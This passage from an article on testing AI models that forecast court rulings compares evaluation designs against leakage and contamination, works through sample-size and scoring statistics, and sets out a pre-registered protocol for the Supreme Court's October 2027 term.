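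Registering forecasts before the ruling is slow, which is probably the main reason so few researchers do it. A model with a true accuracy of 82% needs about 175 cases to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of statistical significance, that it beats a rule with 73% accuracy. The Supreme Court now takes about three terms to decide that many cases, and developers will have replaced the model long before then. Scoring the model's probabilities, rather than only whether its answers were right, would yield more information from each case. The federal appeals courts would provide enough cases much sooner.

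## Which evaluation designs rule out which errors

Registering forecasts and then waiting for rulings is slow, so most researchers test their models on decided cases and try to prevent particular errors. The table compares seven designs. "Yes" means the design prevents the error without further precautions.

| Design | Outcome phrases | Hindsight | Contamination | Leaky search | Base-rate accuracy | Selective reporting |
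|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chronological split | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Masked judgment text | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pre-decision documents only | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cases after the knowledge cutoff | No | No | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Models trained on dated text | No | No | Mostly | No | No | No |
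| Registered forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Under any design, a model can score well by predicting "reverse" every time. Only a comparison with a reference forecast exposes this, and a researcher can add one to any design. The six backtests also allow selective reporting, because a researcher can try many versions of a model on decided cases and publish only the best one.

A **random split** tests a model on cases that the researcher did not train it on. It does not change the text of each case, so the writer's hindsight and phrases that reveal the outcome remain. A language model may have learned the rulings in its original training, and a search tool can still find them.

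A **chronological split** keeps later cases out of the researcher's own training data. That is enough to prevent contamination in a model built from scratch, such as the random forest of Katz and colleagues, but an ordinary language model may have been pretrained on the later rulings. The split also doesn't stop the case text or search results from revealing the outcome.

**Masked judgment text.** Masking removes only the giveaway phrases that someone has identified, such as the 200 in the Employment Tribunal study. The facts that remain are still the ones the judge chose to include. A model may still recognize the case, and a search tool may still find the ruling.

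Giving the model only the briefs filed before a decision prevents the ruling from leaking through quotations or search results. Hindsight can still enter if a researcher chooses the cases after they are decided, or if a language model that has been exposed to the results summarizes the briefs. The model may also recognize a case from its briefs and recall the outcome.

Testing a model on cases decided after its knowledge cutoff helps prevent it from recalling the outcomes. Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved most coding-contest problems published before its cutoff but failed on later ones. Stated cutoffs can be wrong, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using the model's release date or leaving a gap of a few months. Even then, the text of a recent judgment reveals the outcome as much as that of an old one, and Zhang and colleagues found that search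 remains a problem even with a date limit.

**Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date** avoid contamination to the extent that the text is dated correctly. But a model trained on text up to 2017 can still pick up on a giveaway phrase or a slanted statement of facts in a 2018 judgment, and a search tool could give it the result.

**Registering forecasts** before the ruling makes all four kinds of leakage impossible, because no judgment, news report or training text about the outcome exists yet. Selective reporting is still possible unless the registration covers a complete list of cases.

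Researchers can combine designs. Stiglitz, for example, combined a chronological split, documents from before the ruling, and a base model released before the test term.

### Cleaner tests have fewer cases

Katz and colleagues could test their model on about 28,000 decisions because they used database fields coded after the rulings. The registered 2002 contest covered 68 cases, and the National Law Review's forecast of *Chatrie* covered one.

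The standard error measures how much an accuracy figure would typically vary by chance. For accuracy *a* on *n* independent cases, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For 73% accuracy on 56 cases, this is about 6 percentage points. Halving it to 3 points requires four times as many cases, or four full terms.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate that a moderately noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a contest with 50 questions. The Supreme Court decides only slightly more cases than that in a term.

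Restricting a test to cases decided after the knowledge cutoff also limits its size. Paleka and colleagues point out that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, which leaves fewer resolved questions that a current model could not have seen.

### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

Some court terms are easier to predict than others, so two equally good forecasters tested on cases from different terms may get different scores. Testing them on the same cases removes this problem and reduces the effect of chance.

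For accuracy, only the cases on which the forecasters disagree matter. If both are right or both are wrong, the difference between their scores does not change. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the first forecaster gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. Then

difference in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Stiglitz's model disagreed with "always reverse" in nine of 56 cases and was right in seven of them. This makes the model 8.9 points more accurate than the rule, with a standard error of 5.2 points. If the model and the rule had the same accuracies but were tested on separate sets of 56 cases, the standard error would be 7.8 points, and reducing it to 5.2 would take more than twice as many cases.

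Total scores alone may not show how strong the evidence is. Suppose one forecaster gets four more cases right than another. If they disagreed in only four cases, and were equally good, the first would be right in all four about 6% of the time. If they disagreed in 24 cases and split them 14 to 10, equally good forecasters would produce a lead at least that large for the first about 27% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish every prediction, not just the totals.

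Scoring probabilities rather than picks can greatly reduce the number of cases needed, because two forecasters' scores can differ even when they pick the same side. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts vary around a 70% reversal rate with a standard deviation of 15 points, about the spread of Stiglitz's forecasts. On average, its Brier score would be about 0.02 better than that of a constant 70% forecast. A test would need roughly 210 cases, or four terms, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. The same model would pick the right side only about 1.3 points more often than "always reverse", and detecting that would take around 4,400 cases, or nearly 80 terms.

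### Why nine votes are not nine observations

A term with 56 cases has about 500 votes, which seems to solve the problem of sample size. But if a model misjudges a case, it often gets several votes wrong at once. The standard correction is

equivalent independent votes = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of votes, *m* the average number per case, and *ρ* the correlation between a model's errors on different justices in the same case. If *ρ* is 0, an error on one justice says nothing about the others. If it is 1, the model gets all the votes in a case right or all of them wrong. The table applies the formula to the 501 votes in Stiglitz's test, where accuracy was 74%.

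| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 279 | 2.6 points |
| 0.3 | 148 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 56 | 5.9 points |

Researchers can avoid estimating *ρ* by using a bootstrap. A program draws 56 cases at random from the original 56, allowing repeats and keeping all the votes in each case together, then recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and uses the spread of the scores as the margin of error.

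Cases in the same term can also be related, which can reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin that determines whether a series of other coins lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who says 50% for every flip is perfectly calibrated, but one who bets on the hidden coin and guesses right gets a better score.

In a contest to predict court decisions, the outcomes of many cases might depend on a single unknown, such as whether the justices will be unusually deferential to the president that year. If many models enter, the winner may be one that guessed this correctly and forecast with high confidence. Adding a second term guards against this better than adding cases from the same term, because it tests the model's guess again.

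### A protocol for October Term 2027

Suppose a team wants to test two language models on the Supreme Court term that begins in October 2027. Before the first argument, the team publishes a plan that covers every case argued that term, including cases the Court adds later. The plan excludes emergency applications, which the Court usually handles without full briefing and argument, and disputes that start in the Supreme Court, which have no lower judgment to reverse.

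Each model receives the lower court's decision, the petition and the parties' main briefs, and makes a forecast the day before argument. It makes a second forecast within 24 hours of the Court posting the transcript, which is the only new document it receives. The difference between the two scores measures how much the argument helped. The 24-hour limit also means that most of the second forecasts come before the justices' private vote.

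The team publishes a hash of each forecast on the day it is made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Publishing it proves that the forecast existed by that day without revealing the forecast to the people whose forecasts will be compared with it.

The main test is run without search. In a separate run with search, the team saves every query and every page the model reads. The ruling cannot leak into these pages, but other people's forecasts can, and a model could do well by copying them. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring whether they improve on it.

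The team uses dated model versions through the developer's API instead of a chat app, because a developer can change an app's hidden instructions at any time. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's app mentioned the January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was in November 2024. At least one of the two models should have public weights so that others can repeat the test. Each model answers five times, as in Lu's study, and the average is its forecast. A model released in January can join the test, but the team compares it with the others only on the cases they all forecast.

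The plan's reference forecasts include a constant 71% chance of reversal, which is the Court's reversal rate since 2007, and a simple ideological rule based on scores published before the term. Where a prediction market or crowd covers a case, the team also records the market or crowd forecast at the same two times.

The plan's one main result is the difference in Brier score between each model's forecasts after argument and a constant forecast of 71%. The team calculates the margin of error by resampling whole cases. Accuracy, calibration, individual votes and the forecasts made before argument are secondary results. If a model fails to answer, the team enters 71%, so skipping hard cases gains nothing.

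Paleka and colleagues also recommend the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It punishes confident errors severely, so one wrongly recorded result can dominate the average. They show that if 1% of results are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly, a forecaster gets the best expected score by keeping every forecast between about 2% and 98%. A clear rule for recording outcomes reduces this problem:

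| How the case ends | Case score | Vote score |
|---|---|---|
| The Court affirms | Affirm | All justices who took part |
| The Court reverses or vacates any part of the judgment | Reverse | All justices who took part |
| The justices tie 4–4 | Affirm | None, because the votes are secret |
| The Court dismisses the case without deciding it | None, but listed in the results | None |
| One opinion resolves two cases differently | One score per case, resampled together | One set per case, resampled together |
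| The Court orders reargument in a later term | The original forecasts stand until the ruling | The same |

To account for dismissals, each model gives separate probabilities for reversal, affirmance and dismissal. Suppose a model gives 66%, 30% and 4% before argument, and 82%, 16% and 2% after it. The main score uses the chance of reversal if the Court decides the case, which is 66/96, or 69%, before argument and 82/98, or 84%, after it. If the Court reverses, the squared errors are 0.098 before argument and 0.027 after it, compared with 0.084 for the constant forecast, so the model beats the constant forecast only after argument.

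The team does not announce scores until the Court has decided every case that will not be reargued. Unanimous rulings tend to come early, so the cases decided by March are not typical of the term. Paleka and colleagues found a related problem in general forecasting datasets that include only questions resolved by a certain date. In one dataset, that cutoff made at least 10% of the answers trivial to work out.

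### How general forecasting tests compare

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuously updated test of general forecasting, follows many of the same rules. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, all about events that have not happened yet. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others from templates applied to data such as share prices and conflict statistics. Developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. If a model skips a question, ForecastBench enters the crowd's forecast for market questions and 50% for the others.

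Its great advantage over a court test is that it has more questions, but many are repetitive. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in one collection came from a single conflict database. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) questions the relevance of others, such as those about chess players' ratings.

Market questions can also take a long time to resolve. Until they do, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This gives early results, but a model that correctly disagrees with the crowd loses points until the outcome is known.

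*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had received. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none of those with enough resolved questions did better than the price. A strong score on market questions may therefore come mostly from the market price.

Comparisons between AI systems and people are more reliable when both forecast the same questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of the 2024 predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'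 predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, with a margin of error of about 9. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead over a team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points by summer 2026. That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the test cannot show who is ahead now, although it could detect the large gap in 2025.

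### What court cases add and lack

Besides their public filings and clear outcomes, court cases have two advantages over these general questions. The Court sets the list of cases, so a researcher who covers all of them cannot favor easy ones. The nine votes let researchers check whether a model that predicted the right winner also predicted the right coalition.

Apart from the small number of cases, the main disadvantage of testing on court decisions is the narrow subject. A good record on one court is little evidence of skill at forecasting wars or elections, and vice versa. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to other kinds of questions. Registered forecasts for a complete court term would test one of those other kinds.

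### Larger dockets

The federal courts of appeals handle tens of thousands of cases a year, enough to solve the sample size problem. With 1,000 appeals and the First Circuit's 14.4% reversal rate, the accuracy of always predicting "affirm" would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6 for a Supreme Court term.

Brier scores would not be directly comparable with those for the Supreme Court, because a constant forecast at the true reversal rate would score about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the Supreme Court. The comparison should therefore use skill scores.

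Adding cases also adds work and new sources of error. The team would have to collect thousands of briefs, many from court systems that charge for access. Many appeals end without oral argument, so the team could not make the protocol's second forecast for them. Three-judge panels change from case to case, so there is less information about how any particular group votes. Similar appeals may depend on the same unsettled legal question, and one new precedent could decide dozens of them. The team should resample those appeals as a group, as it does with the nine votes in a Supreme Court case.

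A random sample would keep the work manageable. For example, the team could announce in advance that it will forecast every appeal argued in two circuits, limited to those with docket numbers ending in 3. Where a court names the panel early enough, the team could set the forecast date after the panel is known.

The European Court of Human Rights is a smaller alternative. Medvedeva and colleagues had about 500 test cases a year, roughly nine times as many as in a Supreme Court term, with public documents from before the judgment. Those documents give only the applicant's side.
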